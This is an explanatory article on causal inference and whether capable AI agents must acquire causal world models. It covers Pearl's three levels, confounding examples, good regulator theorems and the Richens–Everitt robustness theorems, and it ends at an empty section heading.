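# Will advanced AI systems learn to reason about cause and effect, and what would a causal AI look like?

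## How causal knowledge differs from prediction

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, such as whether a drug cures a headache, whether a higher price will cut sales, or whether a patient would have lived under another treatment. This is a different skill from prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm very well, but pushing the needle down won't start one. Modern AI systems get most of their abilities from training on recorded data, and it is not obvious that they need causal knowledge or could acquire it.

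Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of the modern mathematics of causation, argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that learning systems working from statistics alone cannot reason about actions or about what might have been. He concluded that such systems cannot be the basis of human-level AI. Other researchers think that a system that copes with enough different situations must have acquired causal knowledge. Both camps use the vocabulary of causal inference, the study of what interventions do. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that this study requires assumptions beyond those that suffice for correlations.

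### Graphs and interventions

A causal model describes which variables affect which, and how, so that it can predict what happens when someone changes one of them from outside. Its causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Hobbhahn and Seiler's *Causality, Transformative AI and alignment* uses the example of a light switch and a bulb, with a node for each and an arrow from the switch to the bulb. A more detailed graph puts the electric current in between, as switch → current → bulb. This graph has no arrow directly from the switch to the bulb because the switch affects the bulb only through the current. Anyone who knows that the wire is dead, for example because of a blackout, can therefore ignore the switch when predicting whether the bulb is lit.

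Intervening on a variable, written do(X = x), means setting its value from outside rather than observing it. A dark bulb is usually evidence that the switch is off, but not if someone has just unscrewed the bulb.

To put numbers on a graph, one adds the probabilities of each variable's values given the values of its parents, meaning the variables with arrows into it. Graph and probabilities together make a Bayesian network, and the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product with one factor per variable:

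P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable Vᵢ. Nothing in this is causal yet, since the arrows could be mere bookkeeping for correlations. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, a paper from Google DeepMind, give the extra condition that makes it a causal Bayesian network. The same ingredients must also yield the right probabilities after any intervention, through the truncated factorisation formula:

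P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), with the product running only over variables outside X

This holds for states in which X has the value x, and every other state has probability zero. One removes the factor for the variable that the intervention sets and leaves the other factors unchanged. For example, after someone unscrews a bulb, the current no longer determines whether the bulb is lit, but the switch still controls the current as before.

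### Shorts and ice cream

Suppose a man sometimes wears shorts and sometimes buys an ice cream. The sun affects both, and neither affects the other. Let Z = 1 on sunny days, X = 1 when he wears shorts and Y = 1 when he buys an ice cream, so that the graph is X ← Z → Y. The numbers are:

- P(Z=1) = 0.5, so half of all days are sunny.
- P(X=1 | Z) = 0.8 with sun and 0.2 without.
- P(Y=1 | Z) = 0.6 with sun and 0.1 without.

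Suppose that out of 1,000 days, 500 are sunny and 500 are dull. He wears shorts on 400 of the sunny days and 100 of the dull ones, and trousers on the rest. When he wears shorts, he has ice cream on 240 of the 400 sunny days and 10 of the 100 dull ones, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 250/500 = 0.5. When he wears trousers, he has ice cream on 60 of the 100 sunny days and 40 of the 400 dull ones, so P(Y=1 | X=0) = 100/500 = 0.2.

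Now somebody hides all his trousers. He wears shorts every day whatever the weather, the factor P(X | Z) drops out of the product, and only P(Z) and P(Y | Z) are left:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

Hiding the shorts instead gives 0.35 again.

Suppose an ice-cream seller can see a man coming but cannot see the sky. The best forecast the man's clothes allow is that he will buy with probability 0.5 if he is wearing shorts and 0.2 if he is wearing trousers. A seller deciding whether to give away shorts to increase sales needs the probability that the man will buy if he is given shorts to wear, which is 0.35. That is also his ordinary rate of buying ice cream, so the giveaway would not increase sales. The difference between 0.5 and 0.2 reflects a real correlation, but none of it is caused by the shorts.

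The sun is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither affects the other. Confounders can also distort a real effect, or even make it appear reversed. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented disease to which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors give the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone had to take the drug, and 40% would if nobody took it, so a health official who relied on the survival records would wrongly conclude that giving it to everyone would save lives.

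### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels. The first, observing, covers what seeing one thing implies about another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste will probably also buy floss. Sales records are enough to answer that. The second, intervening, covers the effects of actions, such as what will happen if the shop doubles the price of toothpaste. Old records are a poor guide here, because the price may last have been that high during a shortage or a boom, and customers may react differently to a plain price rise. The third, imagining otherwise, covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what did happen. For example, given that Joe left college after two years and earns a certain salary, what would he earn if he had finished?

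A causal Bayesian network is too coarse for Joe's case, because it has only probabilities and the question is about one person. A structural causal model is more detailed. It has unobserved background variables with a probability distribution over them, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from its parents and the background variables. All the randomness is in the background variables, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine every other variable. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant.

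For the man in shorts, let the background variable behind Y be his appetite that day, a random number between 0 and 1. He buys an ice cream if the number is below 0.6 on a sunny day, or below 0.1 on a dull one. His clothes do not appear in the function. Suppose that yesterday he wore shorts and bought an ice cream, and we want to know whether he would have bought it in trousers. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) sets out the usual calculation in three steps. Abduction uses what happened to update the background variables. Of the 250 days with both shorts and ice cream, 240 were sunny, so the probability of sun rises from 0.5 to 0.96, and his appetite number must have been below the threshold for that day's weather. Action changes his clothes to trousers. Prediction then reruns the functions with the same weather and appetite, and he certainly buys the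 ice cream again.

So three questions about trousers and ice cream have three different answers:

| Level | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | He is wearing trousers today. Will he buy an ice cream? | 0.20 |
| Intervening | If someone makes him wear trousers, will he buy one? | 0.35 |
| Imagining otherwise | He wore shorts yesterday and bought one. Would he have done so in trousers? | 1.00 |

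A model that can answer questions at a higher level can also answer those at the lower levels, but the reverse is not true. Even perfect experiments leave counterfactual questions unanswered, because nobody can take a patient who received a drug and repeat the same week without it. In Bareinboim and colleagues' example of an invented disease, the drug would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died, but would have killed nearly 90% of the untreated patients who survived. The doctors were choosing well whom to treat, although treating everyone would do great harm. An experiment that measured only average survival with and without the drug would not reveal this.

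### What data leave open

Facts at one level almost never determine the facts at the next. A higher level "collapses" into a lower one if every model that agrees with the true structural causal model on everything at the lower level also agrees with it on everything at the higher level. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that almost no model has such a collapse, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. Here "almost no" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have a collapse with probability zero.

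Every causal model has a rival that gives the same probabilities for what anyone observes but different effects of interventions. When the visible variables depend on one another, the proof builds this rival by deleting every arrow between them and moving all the dependence into a single hidden common cause. Counterfactuals, however, can be determined from the effects of interventions in special cases, for instance when the relationships are deterministic. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses different mathematics to reach a similar conclusion, that the models that permit substantial causal conclusions without assumptions form a "meager" set, a topologist's term for negligible.

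Two simple causal models can predict the same trial results but disagree about what would have happened to a particular patient. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, one coin flip decides who gets a treatment and a second decides who recovers and who dies. Treatment and recovery are unrelated, so a randomised trial would find no effect. In an altered version of the model, the second coin instead sorts people into those who recover only if treated and those who recover only if untreated. Half the people in each arm still recover, so the trial result is the same. But for a patient who was treated and died, the original model implies that they would certainly have died without the treatment too, while the altered model implies that they would certainly have recovered.

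The theorem establishes only that a rival exists. The rival could be contrived, and a scientist might have good reasons to dismiss it, but those reasons would have to come from outside the data. Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power can replace them. Pearl concludes that a system which only optimises some property of observed data remains at the level of observing, whatever its objective. That is right for purely passive observations, but it does not follow for data that include the results of experiments.

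The direction of an arrow is the simplest thing that observation can leave open. Suppose nobody recorded the sun, and the only data are the man's shorts and ice creams. On 25% of days he has both, on 25% shorts only, on 10% ice cream only and on 40% neither. One can reproduce these figures with a graph in which shorts cause ice cream: he wears shorts half the time, then buys with probability 0.5 in shorts and 0.2 in trousers. One can equally well start from ice cream, which he buys with probability 0.35, and let it cause shorts, with probability 0.25/0.35 ≈ 0.71 after an ice cream and 0.25/0.65 ≈ 0.38 otherwise. And there is the true graph, with the hidden sun. All three match the records perfectly, on any number of days. They part only when someone intervenes:

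| Causal graph | P(ice cream) after imposing shorts | P(shorts) after imposing ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Shorts → ice cream | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ice cream → shorts | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Shorts ← sun → ice cream | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Making people wear shorts rules out either the top graph or the other two. If the other two remain, we need a second experiment, this time on ice cream, to tell them apart.

Recording more variables may not reveal the direction of causation. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain X → Z → Y with the reverse chain Y → Z → X. If each link copies its input with a one-in-ten chance of error, the two chains generate identical data. Setting X to 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 to 0.82 in the forward chain but leaves it at 0.5 in the backward chain.

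A quantity is identifiable when the available data and assumptions fix it uniquely, given unlimited data. The direction of the arrow between shorts and ice cream is not identifiable from the joint record of the two. With a record of the sun and the assumption that the sun is their only common cause, the effect of shorts on ice cream is identifiable, by what statisticians call adjustment:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summing over the values z of Z

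We can average the ice-cream rates for sunny days in shorts (0.6) and dull days in shorts (0.1), weighting them by how common sunny and dull days are overall, rather than among days in shorts. This gives 0.35 without an experiment. More generally, if the graph is known and has no hidden confounders, we can calculate the result of any intervention on its variables from recorded data.

Hidden confounders can make it impossible to work out the effect of an intervention from observed data, even when the causal graph is right. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same graph and the same observable data. Setting X to 1 makes Y = 1 with probability 1/8 in one model and 5/8 in the other. The assumption that there are no hidden confounders is also hard to check. Pearl notes that for a graph in which Z affects X and Y, and X may affect Y, the data can neither support nor refute that assumption.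 If the graph is wrong, the effect calculated from it may be wrong too.

### Training, shifts and regret

Empirical risk minimisation means training a model to make its average error on a dataset as small as possible. Given enough records of the man's shorts and ice creams, but none of the weather, a model trained this way will forecast 0.5 and 0.2, which are correct for further days of the same sort.

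A distribution shift occurs when a model is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. If the man's employer makes shorts compulsory, for example, he might buy an ice cream on only 35% of the days he wears shorts, and the forecast of 0.5 would be too high. Richens and Everitt model such shifts as interventions on the process that generates the data, though they acknowledge that some shifts, such as a change in which cases get into the dataset, don't naturally fit that description. The link between shorts and ice cream is a spurious correlation, meaning that it helps prediction in the training data but fails when conditions change. Causal confusion occurs when a learned model relies on such a correlate of the outcome instead of its cause.

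A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions, and a world model is information that predicts how the environment will respond to those actions. Regret is how much worse the agent does than the best possible policy. Suppose a software agent runs the ice-cream stall, earns 1 for each sale to the man, and pays 0.10 a day to give him a free pair of shorts. If it mistakes the correlation between shorts and sales for an effect, it expects to earn 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 a day with the giveaway and 0.35 without, so it gives him the shorts. It earns 0.25, so its regret is 0.10 a day. If the agent only has to guess from the man's clothes whether to get a cone ready, and nothing about the man or the weather changes, its regret is zero.

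## The claim that selection for achieving goals produces causal knowledge

Suppose a company owns hundreds of ice-cream stalls and puts a different software agent in charge of each. Every month it scraps the least profitable agents and copies the rest. An agent that gives away shorts because it believes shorts cause ice-cream sales will soon be scrapped. The company never has to teach the surviving agents about confounders, because it selects only on profits, and profits depend on what the agents' actions cause.

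This is a selection argument, meaning an argument that whatever process favours success at some task will favour systems with a certain property. Here the property is causal knowledge, and the process could just as well be the training of a neural network, biological evolution or competition between firms. The argument has four steps, and each is open to doubt:

1. Actions achieve goals only through their effects, so a successful agent has to pick actions that cause what it wants. The doubt is about how much it needs to know. If one action works whatever happens, an agent can take it in complete ignorance.
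2. Conditions vary. But they may vary too little, in training or in use, for any important correlation to break.
3. A system that tracks only correlations fails when they break. But some correlations hold almost everywhere, and relying on a bad one may cost very little.
4. So a process that rewards success will favour systems that track causes. But it can only choose among the systems it comes up with, and recorded data may not be enough to produce one that is right about causes. It also gives equal rewards to any two systems that act alike, whatever goes on inside them.

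Another worry about the last step is that a system can achieve its goals with inaccurate causal beliefs. Hobbhahn and Seiler suspect that people see causes where there are none, because for our ancestors it was probably deadlier to miss a real cause than to imagine a false one. If so, evolution selected for a kind of causal thinking that infers causes too readily. They worry that language models will pick up the same habit from human writing.

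Someone who accepts the selection argument can agree with Pearl that human-level AI needs causal knowledge but be more optimistic than he is about training. If training ever produces a system that acts as successfully as people do in a changing world, that system must have picked up causal knowledge.

### Four things the conclusion can mean

"The system has causal knowledge" is ambiguous, and evidence for one reading is often no evidence for another.

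| Possible meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| The system behaves as one with causal knowledge would | Change what its actions lead to, give it a chance to find out, and measure its regret |
| Someone could recover a causal model from its behaviour | Record its choices in many situations, work out a causal model from the choices alone, and compare that model with the truth |
| It contains a causal model and uses it | Find the part that encodes the model, alter it, and check that the system's actions change to match |
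| It reasons explicitly with causal concepts | Give it an unfamiliar problem, and check that it separates causes from mere correlates and acts on the answer |

An agent could run an ice-cream stall from a long printed list of what to do in each situation. If a good statistician wrote the list, the agent would behave well in every situation on it, and an outsider could learn something about the ice-cream trade by studying its choices. But there would be no model inside the agent for anyone to find and alter. And a system could talk fluently about causes and confounders while its actions depended on something else entirely. (Engineers could also build explicit causal reasoning in by hand instead of waiting for selection to produce it.)

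Mathematicians have made the most progress on the meaning that involves recovering a model from behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that one can extract a predictive model of the environment from the policy of any agent that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Much less can be extracted when there is only a single goal, and Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) worked out exactly how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They consider an environment with n states and m actions in each, where the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another are unknown. A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ policies. Relabelling the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is, so every policy is equally likely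 at the outset to be the best. Learning which policy is best for a given goal therefore provides log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

With three states and two actions, the policy contains 3 bits of information. A full description of the same environment takes 12 separate probabilities, each anywhere from 0 to 1. So the policy shows which action is best in each state but very little about what the actions do. Harwood and colleagues also make no claim about how an agent represents this information, and the agent with the printed list would satisfy their theorem.

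### Agents as systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it sets off to the left.

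If the ice is then made so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, the mouse will, after enough tries, start setting off to the left in order to end up on the right. The mouse is an agent because it changes its behavior in response to the change in the ice. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

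To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues add a second node to the causal graph for every variable, which represents the rule that sets the variable's value. An arrow from the rule for the ice to the rule for the mouse's choices means that a change in the ice changes how the mouse chooses, if the mouse can learn of the change. Experiments can reveal these arrows, and an algorithm then uses them to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

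Under this definition, a thermostat counts as an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat carries on as before and makes a cold room colder. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, in the same way. The training process adapts to what actions do, but the frozen policy generally does not.

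This is a problem for the selection argument, because training may be sensitive to causes and still produce a system as inflexible as a thermostat. There are exceptions, such as a policy with a memory, which could detect halfway through a task that its actions are not having their usual effects and try different ones without further training.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that success requires a model is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). The paper is about a regulator that responds to events in a system to keep the outcome steady, as air traffic controllers do with the planes around an airport. S is what the system does, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. Regulation succeeds when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable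 Z is, and it is zero when the same outcome occurs every time.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its response R as a function of the system's state S, written R = h(S). Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes responds in a way that leads to one outcome, and sometimes in a way that leads to another. Shifting its choices towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcome more predictable, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can still switch between responses that lead to the same outcome, but the switching achieves nothing. The simplest one doesn't switch, so it always responds to the same state in the same way, which is what R = h(S) means.

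From this, Conant and Ashby concluded that a good regulator must be a model of its system, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. The proof doesn't support such strong conclusions, because it allows h to be any function, including a constant one. Suppose a freezer always runs at full power and keeps ice cream frozen in all weather. The outcome never varies, so its entropy is zero, and the freezer's response is a constant function of the weather. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the freezer is a model of the weather. So is an oven that reliably melts the ice cream, since low entropy requires only that the outcome be predictable, whether the ice cream ends up frozen or melted.

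In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper. He also objected that the regulator in the proof receives the exact state of the system as input, so a device that merely copied its input to its output could count as a model.

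One way to stop freezers from counting is to give credit only for success that an ignorant regulator could not have achieved. A theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd does this, and *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains it with earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs block much of the noise without registering anything about it. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound and produce its inverse, so what they do depends closely on what the noise is. The theorem is an inequality:

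ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A)

Here ΔH is the amount by which a policy reduces entropy, and ΔH_blind is the largest reduction any policy could achieve without observing the state of the world. I(X; A) is the mutual information between the initial state X and the action A, which is the number of bits that one provides about the other. Each bit of entropy reduction beyond ΔH_blind therefore requires at least one bit of information about the world.

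The same post describes a guessing game. A computer picks five random bits, and a player types in five bits, trying to make the computer's output as predictable as possible. If the two strings match, the computer prints all zeros. Otherwise it prints its own string. A player who sees none of the computer's bits can reduce the output's entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. Seeing one bit first reduces it to 4.85, seeing two reduces it to 4.63, and seeing all five reduces it to zero. The game addresses the freezer case, but it covers only knowledge of the world's current state. A player who knows the computer's string can still play badly if they don't know what the computer does when the strings match.

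### When a system has to store a model

Wentworth's own repair concerns what a regulator keeps in memory. For example, an ice cream seller might look at the sky each morning and leave a short note for the afternoon shift. In the afternoon, a wholesaler offers an extra tub at a price nobody knows in advance. The tub will bring in 1 if the sun comes out and nothing otherwise, so the afternoon shift should buy it whenever the probability of sun is higher than the price.

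If the price were always 0.50, the note would only need to be "buy" or "don't buy". If the price could be anything between 0 and 1, a morning with a 60% chance of sun needs a different note from a morning with a 70% chance, because the right decision differs at a price of 0.65. Two mornings with different clouds but the same chance of sun can share a note. So the shortest note that never leads to a mistake records only the probability of sun.

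Wentworth proved a general version of this under four conditions. The regulator must make optimal decisions. Information must arrive in at least two rounds, so that the regulator has to store some of it. The regulator must store as little as possible. The later information must be able to present enough different problems that any difference in beliefs about the system would matter in at least one of them. What the regulator stores then corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the first round of information. Wentworth used average success instead of entropy, and was unsure whether even his simpler result, on regulators with imperfect information, held for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) later proved a version of that result for entropy.

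This is a much better result than the original, because it is about something inside the regulator. But the seller's note only forecasts the chance of sun, not what would happen if somebody handed out shorts. The theorem could be made to cover causal knowledge by letting the unknown "state" include which causal graph is true. The regulator would then have to store the probability of each graph, but only if some of its later decisions depended on the difference. Whether it needs causal knowledge therefore depends mostly on the variety of its tasks. Real neural networks also fit the theorem's conditions only loosely, since they don't make perfectly optimal decisions or store as little information as possible.

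Wentworth later proposed a research programme of this kind. *Selection Theorems* (2021) called for theorems about which types of agent natural selection, machine learning or economic competition will favour across a broad class of environments. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) set the goal of proving that any system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. These must be separate parts, with limited interaction between them and everything else. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a proof. Wentworth gives "zero credit" to theorems about behaviour alone, and he puts the good regulator theorem in that category.

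One commenter replied by describing a planner that never stores a world model. It draws a batch of candidate models, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts its plan slightly in the direction that would improve it under each model, giving more weight to the better-fitting ones. It then repeats the process with a new batch. It should eventually reach the same plan as an agent that first settles its beliefs and then plans, but it would generally need more computation. So perhaps pressure to be efficient favours a separate world model, even if an agent can succeed without one.

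### Beliefs in the eye of the observer

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead ask only whether an observer can interpret a regulator as having beliefs. In their set-up, the agent acts according to its internal state, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the reading updates the agent's state. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are good. The agent is a good regulator if the agent and environment never leave some set of good combinations once they are in it. The observer finds the agent's "beliefs" in a given internal state by listing the environment states that occur with that internal state in the set.

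Suppose a thermostat's owner wants to keep the room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by a degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the reading reaches 24 and on when it falls to 20. Once this cycle is established, "on" occurs only at temperatures from 20 to 23, and "off" only at temperatures from 21 to 24. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24. When the reading reaches 24, the thermostat switches to "off", and the new belief is consistent with the reading. Both beliefs imply that the owner's goal is being met.

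Virgo and colleagues proved, without the extra assumptions that Conant and Ashby needed, that every good regulator allows an interpretation like this. Even a doorstop allows one, but it has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that taking this interpretation seriously may not be a good idea. A detective is at the other extreme, updating beliefs and eliminating suspects as the clues come in. Most systems of interest are between these extremes.

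The theorem is more general than its predecessors because it assumes so little about the agent. The observer chooses the goal and the set of combinations, and also supplies the model of the environment, since the proof attributes the real environment to the agent as its model. Someone who did not already know how heaters affect rooms could not learn it by applying this method to a thermostat. The method therefore cannot replace recovering a model from the agent's choices, as Richens and colleagues do, or finding one inside the agent.

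### Better actions and cheaper learning

Hobbhahn and Seiler argue on more practical grounds that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform society, will plausibly have a causal model. They think such models lead to better actions and need less data. They would include causal models that exist only implicitly in a neural network's weights.

They also argue about action that someone who knows only that a drug and a milder illness go together can just take the drug and hope it works. A causal model specifies one explanation of the correlation, which a randomised trial can then test. This is convincing, but an agent may need very little causal knowledge to act well. The ice-cream seller could hand out free shorts on randomly chosen days and find that they don't increase sales, without ever thinking about the sun. Knowing about the sun becomes important when conditions change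 and the old trials no longer apply. Richens and Everitt formalised this idea as a theorem about agents that must cope with many such changes.

Hobbhahn and Seiler concede that correlations are often sufficient. Anyone who hears an alarm should be careful, whatever set it off, but knowing whether the cause was a fire or an earthquake helps them decide what to do next.

Their argument about data begins by counting the numbers needed to describe a set of probabilities. Describing the joint probabilities of 20 yes-or-no variables in full takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers. If the variables fall into four independent groups of five, it takes only 4 × (2⁵ − 1) = 124. This reduction comes from the independence of the groups, not causation. A purely statistical model that left out the links between groups would need just as few numbers, whichever way its arrows pointed and even if it had no arrows.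 Likewise, a chain X → Z → Y of yes-or-no variables and its reverse each take five numbers.

A model that follows the causal direction sometimes needs slightly fewer numbers. If X and Y are independent causes of Z, and all three are binary, a model that goes from causes to effect needs six numbers, while one that starts from Z and works backwards needs seven. But a system looking only for compact descriptions would often have no reason to prefer the causal one.

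### Which model adapts faster?

The more promising part of the argument concerns how models adapt to change. Hobbhahn and Seiler point out that global warming leaves most of physics unchanged, so a model made of separate mechanisms needs new values for only a few of them. In 2020 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues conjectured that the candidate model with the correct causal graph adapts fastest after an intervention. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2021), which Bengio co-wrote, gives counterexamples.

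In the simplest case, X causes Y and each has K possible values. A causal model stores P(X) and P(Y | X), and an "anticausal" model stores P(Y) and P(X | Y). Both fit the original data perfectly. After someone intervenes, each model adjusts its parameters slightly with every new observation. Known results about this kind of training limit the remaining error by an amount that depends mainly on the squared distance between a model's old parameters and the best new ones. In simulations, models that started closer tended to adapt faster.

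When the intervention is on the cause, the causal model has to change only the K parameters of P(X), while the anticausal model has to change all K² + K of its parameters. Le Priol and colleagues proved that the squared distance between the old and new parameters is at least K times as large for the anticausal model.

When the intervention is on the effect, Y no longer depends on X, and the causal model's whole table of P(Y | X) has to change. The anticausal model's tables have to change too, and either model may need the larger change. The causal model needs the smaller one only if the new distribution of Y lies within a certain distance of a point that depends on the old probabilities.

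The man who buys ice cream on 60% of sunny days and 10% of dull ones shows both possibilities. Here the sun is the cause and ice cream the effect, and the distances are squared differences in log-odds:

| Change | Causal model | Anticausal model |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny days go from 50% to 80% | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| He gets an ice cream on a random 50% of days, whatever the weather | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| He gets an ice cream on a random 20% of days, whatever the weather | 3.9 | 4.5 |

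Le Priol and colleagues also ran simulations with K = 20, using 100 random starting distributions for each setting. When they drew the probabilities of the cause, and of the effect given each cause, uniformly at random, the causal model adapted much faster to interventions on the cause. The anticausal model adapted faster to interventions on the effect, but by a smaller margin, so the causal model was still faster on a balanced mixture of the two. When they drew the probabilities symmetrically for cause and effect, the causal model had only a slight advantage for interventions on the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage for interventions on the effect. Results were similar for variables with bell-curve distributions, where the causal model had a slight advantage for interventions on the cause and the two models did equally well for interventions on the effect.

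Training that rewards quick adaptation would therefore favour causal models when most changes start with causes, but it could favour a model whose arrows point from effect to cause when most changes act directly on effects.

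## What an agent must know to cope with changed environments

The models that Le Priol and colleagues compared could keep learning after a change. Richens and Everitt considered an agent that must act well as soon as someone tells it what has changed, without further training. They proved that if an agent can do this for a large enough range of changes, an observer can work out a causal model of its environment from the agent's choices.

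In slides on the result, Richens and Everitt use the example of a medical assistant trained on records of people who take painkillers when they feel ill. A new user takes painkillers all the time because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. An assistant that has learned only that taking painkillers is correlated with disease will be too quick to diagnose a disease. An assistant that has learned why people usually take painkillers, and is told about the prescription, can stop treating the pills as a sign of disease and account for their effect on the symptoms.

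### The agent, its payoff and the changes

The set-up is a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with three kinds of variable. The decision D is what the agent chooses. The utility U is the payoff, which the agent tries to maximize on average. Everything else is a chance variable. Arrows into D come from the variables the agent can see when it decides, and arrows into U come from the variables the payoff depends on.

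Suppose an ice-cream company leaves a freezer running overnight in a locked kiosk. Let the chance variables be X, which is 1 if the power fails during the night, and Y, which is 1 if the ice cream has melted by morning. An agent at head office sees neither. It must make a report D, either "melted" or "frozen". Its utility U depends on D and Y, and is 1 if the report is right and 0 if it is wrong.

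Richens and Everitt call these changes local interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Cutting the power is one, since it sets X to 1 whatever X would have been. Others include raising every temperature by two degrees and turning every yes into a no. The rule "melt the ice cream whenever the power fails" is not local, because it makes Y depend on X. Richens and Everitt exclude such rules because the aim is to discover the causal graph, and a rule like this could create a causal loop. It would do so if melted ice cream were dripping into a socket and causing the power cuts.

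A mixture of local interventions picks one at random with fixed probabilities. For example, someone might cut the power with probability q and otherwise restock the freezer with frozen tubs. The agent receives a description σ of the change as an extra input. For a mixture, it learns the probabilities but not which intervention came up. Its policy is therefore π(d | pa_D, σ), where pa_D is what it sees. Its regret is at most δ if, after every change in the set, its expected payoff is within δ of the best possible.

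There are two main assumptions:

- **The decision does not affect anything in the environment that the payoff depends on.** A report of "melted" doesn't melt the ice cream. In symbols, Desc_D ∩ Anc_U = ∅, so no variable is both downstream of D and upstream of U. Diagnosis and forecasting usually meet this condition, but driving a car does not.
- **The best policy depends on the environment.** This rules out cases like the earlier freezer that ran at full power in all weather.

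The chance variables must also include every common cause of any two of them, although the agent need not see these causes.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 is about a perfect agent, meaning one with zero regret after every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities P(vᵢ | paᵢ) for every variable upstream of the payoff. "Almost" has the same meaning here as in the causal hierarchy theorem. In one kind of exception, X affects how widely Y varies but not Y's average, and the expected payoff depends on Y only through its average. The agent then has no reason to react to changes in X, so its choices reveal nothing about X.

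A variable can affect the payoff merely because the agent sees it. If the kiosk had a thermometer that head office could read, the reading would affect the report and, through the report, the payoff. A perfect agent would then have to know how the thermometer responds to the state of the ice cream. It would also have to know about causes of melting that it never sees, because a change to one of them can change the best report.

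Theorem 2 allows for mistakes. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate model with probabilities P′ that satisfy

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some arrows that stand for weak effects, but it contains no false ones.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone who has the true causal model can calculate the best policy after any of these changes, or after non-local ones, for any payoff that depends on the variables in the model. If each probability in the model is wrong by at most ε, the regret grows in proportion to ε when ε is small. The result for exact models was already known.

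Richens and Everitt sum this up by calling a robust agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. The theorems conclude that the agent knows about interventions, which is more than their assumption that it responds well to them, so the argument is not circular. The agent never gives a probability or mentions a cause. It only picks the option with the highest expected payoff, but those picks are enough to recover the relations between variables that it never sees. In terms of Pearl's three levels, the best decisions after each change are a small part of the facts about interventions, but they determine all the others upstream of the payoff. They do not in general determine counterfactuals.

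### Reading a causal model off the agent's reports

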